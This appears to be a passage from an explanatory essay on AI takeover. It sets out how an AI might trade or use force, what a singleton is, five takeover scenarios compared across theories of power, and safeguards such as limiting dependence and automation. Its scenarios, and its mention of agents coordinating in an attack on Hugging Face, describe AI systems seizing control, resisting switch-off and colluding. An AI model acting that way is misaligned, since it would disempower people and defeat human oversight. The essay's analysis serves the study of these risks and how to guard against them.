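Suppose, with invented figures, that a system can get 60 units of what it wants by trading. By using force, it can get 100 if it wins, but nothing if people manage to switch it off. Trade is better for the system as long as its chance of winning is below 60 per cent. This protection may be temporary, because the system's chance of winning rises as it improves and may pass 60 per cent while people's work is still useful to it. Bales leaves open how often a system would be able to use force effectively while people were still useful to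 it.

He adds a complication from research on war. Trade between two countries seems to make them less likely to fight each other, but trade with many countries may make fighting more likely, since each partner becomes easier to replace. This suggests that a single advanced AI might have more reason to keep the peace than one of several would. But people facing several AI systems could ally with some against the others, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

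For trade to work, a system must also consider how others will respond to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that the usual way of developing AI neglects this. If that is right, developers can't assume that a system will learn to bargain just because bargaining would benefit it.

An AI that deals with people peacefully may still leave them with little say. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares humans to bees, which people look after because bees are useful to them. An AI might look after us for the same reason, or at least keep us around in case we became useful later. But beekeepers decide where the hives go, so in Bales's terms, such a future could avoid incapacitation and still involve disenfranchisement.

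#### Harming people without controlling them

An AI's power-to could also harm people directly. It could steal copper, for example, or use up all the deposits that were easy to reach, though if it invented a better way to mine copper, there might be more for everyone. It could also change the surroundings people live in. Bales cites the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that anyone who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what will be possible for later generations.

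This second route doesn't depend on an intermediate range of ability, because people can get in a system's way without being useful or threatening to it. It leads to disaster most easily if the system has unlimited goals and can take nearly everything. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to reduce the damage it caused as a side effect, much as villagers might pay a factory to pollute less. But it is hard to see what they could offer a system that needed nothing from them.

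#### How likely Bales thinks this is

Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four are about the systems' goals, three about their abilities, numbers and position, and three about the circumstances, such as whether force would work better than cooperation. Disaster could follow even if some of the claims were false, and it would not be certain if they were all true. He thinks the case is fairly strong given the assumptions of the writers most worried about takeover, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative. Rose Hadshar, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reached a similar verdict in 2023, finding it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

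They both wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had the limited goal of doing well on a test. Bales mentions a possibility that fits this case better: many systems with narrow goals might behave like one system with a broad goal if they coordinated.

### Whether a singleton has to be one agent

The idea of a single AI in control of the world owes much to Bostrom's concept of a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major matters such as taxes and territory.

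A singleton can be a whole society as well as one machine or one person. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine and a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic whose citizens disagree about nearly everything. He also allows for a singleton without a government. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour one another in business. Once enough people follow it, the rest may join because they would be worse off outside it. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, Bostrom counts its followers as a singleton. According to the EA Forum's entry on singletons, humanity would have to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

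This last condition is demanding. Nearly everyone could follow the same code about honesty and still have no way to decide together whether to divert an asteroid. To count as an agency, they would need a way to settle new questions, just as the three people needed a procedure for combining their opinions before they could open their school. A thousand copies of an AI model could therefore form a singleton without thinking alike, if they had a reliable way to settle their disagreements.

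Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers both a world republic and a machine that rules alone, but Arendt would separate them. The republic's citizens would have power in her sense, whereas the machine would have only strength and violence. Bostrom gives more weight to what they have in common, because either could solve problems that no country can solve alone, such as stopping an arms race.

A singleton is also different from a takeover. Every country could vote to join a world republic, which would be a singleton formed without a takeover. There would be a takeover but no singleton if three rival AI systems conquered the world and divided it between them.

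The main danger of a bad singleton is that nobody outside it could help. Bostrom points out that people can emigrate from a badly governed country, other states can intervene, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. The Danes could save their Jewish neighbours from the Nazis because Germany did not control Sweden, but a bad singleton would leave no country outside its control. Bostrom thinks surveillance and control of people's minds might make a bad singleton permanent.

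He also thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence about AI, because those larger organisations grew by bringing in more people, and the frightening kind of singleton would not need people.

### Five scenarios

The accounts differ on who has power in a takeover. This is easiest to see if we vary one case, in which an AI system has the goal of controlling the world.

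1. **It needs help and doesn't get it.** The system has money and runs on rented computers, but people supply the electricity and repair the machines. They find out what it wants and refuse to help.
2. **It wins help.** Engineers, army officers and legislators work for it because it has paid or persuaded them.
3. **It has an automated base.** Its factories, power stations and weapons run without people, and it threatens anyone who disobeys.
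4. **Many copies act together.** A thousand copies run such a base. They divide up the work and can disagree or refuse.
5. **It kills everyone.** One system with an automated base destroys humanity and carries on alone.

The table shows what power there is in each case according to each account. The last row is about the causal question of whether people could stop the system by refusing to cooperate.

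| Account | Needs help | Wins help | Automated base | Many copies | Kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Some, but little it can use | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal, shared among the copies | A great deal |
| Dahl and Emerson | Very little, because it depends on people | Power over people, who also have power over it | Almost total power over people | Almost total power over people | None over humans |
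| Arendt | None | Belongs to the system and its helpers together, if they really act in concert | None, only violence | Belongs to the copies as a group | None |
| Foucault | A little, which people easily resist | Passes through its helpers | Power over anyone who can still resist | The same, and power among the copies | Only capacity |
| Consent theory | None | Lasts until the helpers stop | None, though it still gets its way | Comes from the copies' obedience | None |
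| Searle | No institutional power | Institutional power, if people accept it or its agents in some role | Only brute power | Brute power over people | None over humans |
| Could refusal stop it? | Yes | Only if enough helpers refuse | No | Only if enough copies refuse | No |

Some verdicts depend on choices the accounts leave open. Arendt might have denied that copies of an AI could act at all, so the verdict on the copies under her account depends on reading her conditions functionally. Barnes, unlike Searle, would also accept that the copies could have social power among themselves.

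The relational and collective accounts are most useful when the system wins human help, because they focus on the helpers. Takeover with human help may also be the earliest danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an AI-driven takeover would surely be easier if the AI systems were assisting willing humans who already had a good deal of power. If a president used AI to seize control of his country, an engineer or a colonel could still refuse. In Arendt's account, the kind of help also matters. A contractor who moves equipment without knowing whom he works for isn't acting in concert with anyone, so he may leave as soon as he finds out.

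The accounts differ most over the automated base, where the system would have almost total power according to Dahl and Emerson but none according to Arendt. This difference is only about what counts as power, so Arendt's answer doesn't imply that the system would be less dangerous.

When many copies hold the base, they might quarrel, which could give people a way out that they lack against a single system, but people shouldn't count on it. In the discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, one commenter notes that European empires fought one another and still reached settlements that left out their native allies, and expects rival AI systems to do the same to us.

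On relational accounts, a system that threatens to kill everyone has almost total power over people, but that power disappears when the last person dies. We therefore can't use power over people to measure how dangerous an AI is, because it would be zero in the worst possible outcome. The capacity account handles this case better. The system can still build, mine and launch rockets, and nothing in that account suggests that it has become less powerful. Bostrom's concept of a singleton fits the case too. LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and may destroy the existing one when it comes to power.

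### Safeguards

Someone who thinks of power as capacity will want to limit what AI systems can do and what they can acquire. The most direct way to do this is to avoid building the most capable systems. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) recommends this, on the grounds that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. It argues that companies and governments are racing to build one because they assume that intelligence is power and that the power will be theirs.

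Another approach is to increase people's own capacity. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system try to raise a measure of human power based on how wide a range of goals people can attain. The measure takes account of what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect others to do, so even a measure of capacity has to include relations between people.

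A developer could also try to build systems that care only about the near future, since they would have less to gain from accumulating power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI has less reason to leave people anything. Short-sightedness may therefore make a takeover less likely but worse if it happens.

On Emerson's account, the aim should be to keep people from depending too much on any one AI system, and to keep AI systems dependent on people. A hospital that can switch to another supplier, or back to human staff, is in a better position than one that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work. Limiting dependence also protects people from the owners of AI systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity might take over if it had the wrong goals, but would give its owners unparalleled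 power if it did what they wanted. Better control over the AI solves only the first problem. To solve the second, people need some way to resist the owners or stop relying on them.

Arendt's account suggests that people should keep the ability to meet, talk and organise without AI systems that could watch or divide them, and that developers should make it hard for AI systems to organise among themselves. Instructing the systems not to will not be enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* favours voluntary cooperation among many humans and AI systems, and warns that work towards a single AI that shares our values could also help to produce one that doesn't. Such cooperation would be safer only if humans' agreement still mattered.

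Consent theorists would keep people in the jobs that a would-be ruler can't do without. Even if AI designs chips and plans campaigns, people could still run power stations and command weapons. They would also need to agree in advance when to refuse to cooperate. But this safeguard works only while people hold these jobs, so it has to include limits on automating them.

If institutional power comes from people's acceptance, a country can withhold offices from AI systems or make every appointment easy to revoke. This would help against a system that worked through courts and ministries, but not against one that ignored them. Foucault's account draws attention to smaller decisions, such as a school's choice of marking software or an employer's way of ranking applicants. No single off switch would undo thousands of such decisions, so each institution would have to keep its own arrangements open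 to challenge and easy to reverse.

Refusing, withdrawing recognition and organising would all come too late against a system that had an automated base and intended to kill everyone. People would have to stop it from getting the base, or make sure some of them could survive an attack and rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki treat prevention and recovery separately for this reason, but add that both may need the same institutions. A government that had handed its communications and food supply to an AI system might lose both its means of stopping the system and its means of recovering from an attack.
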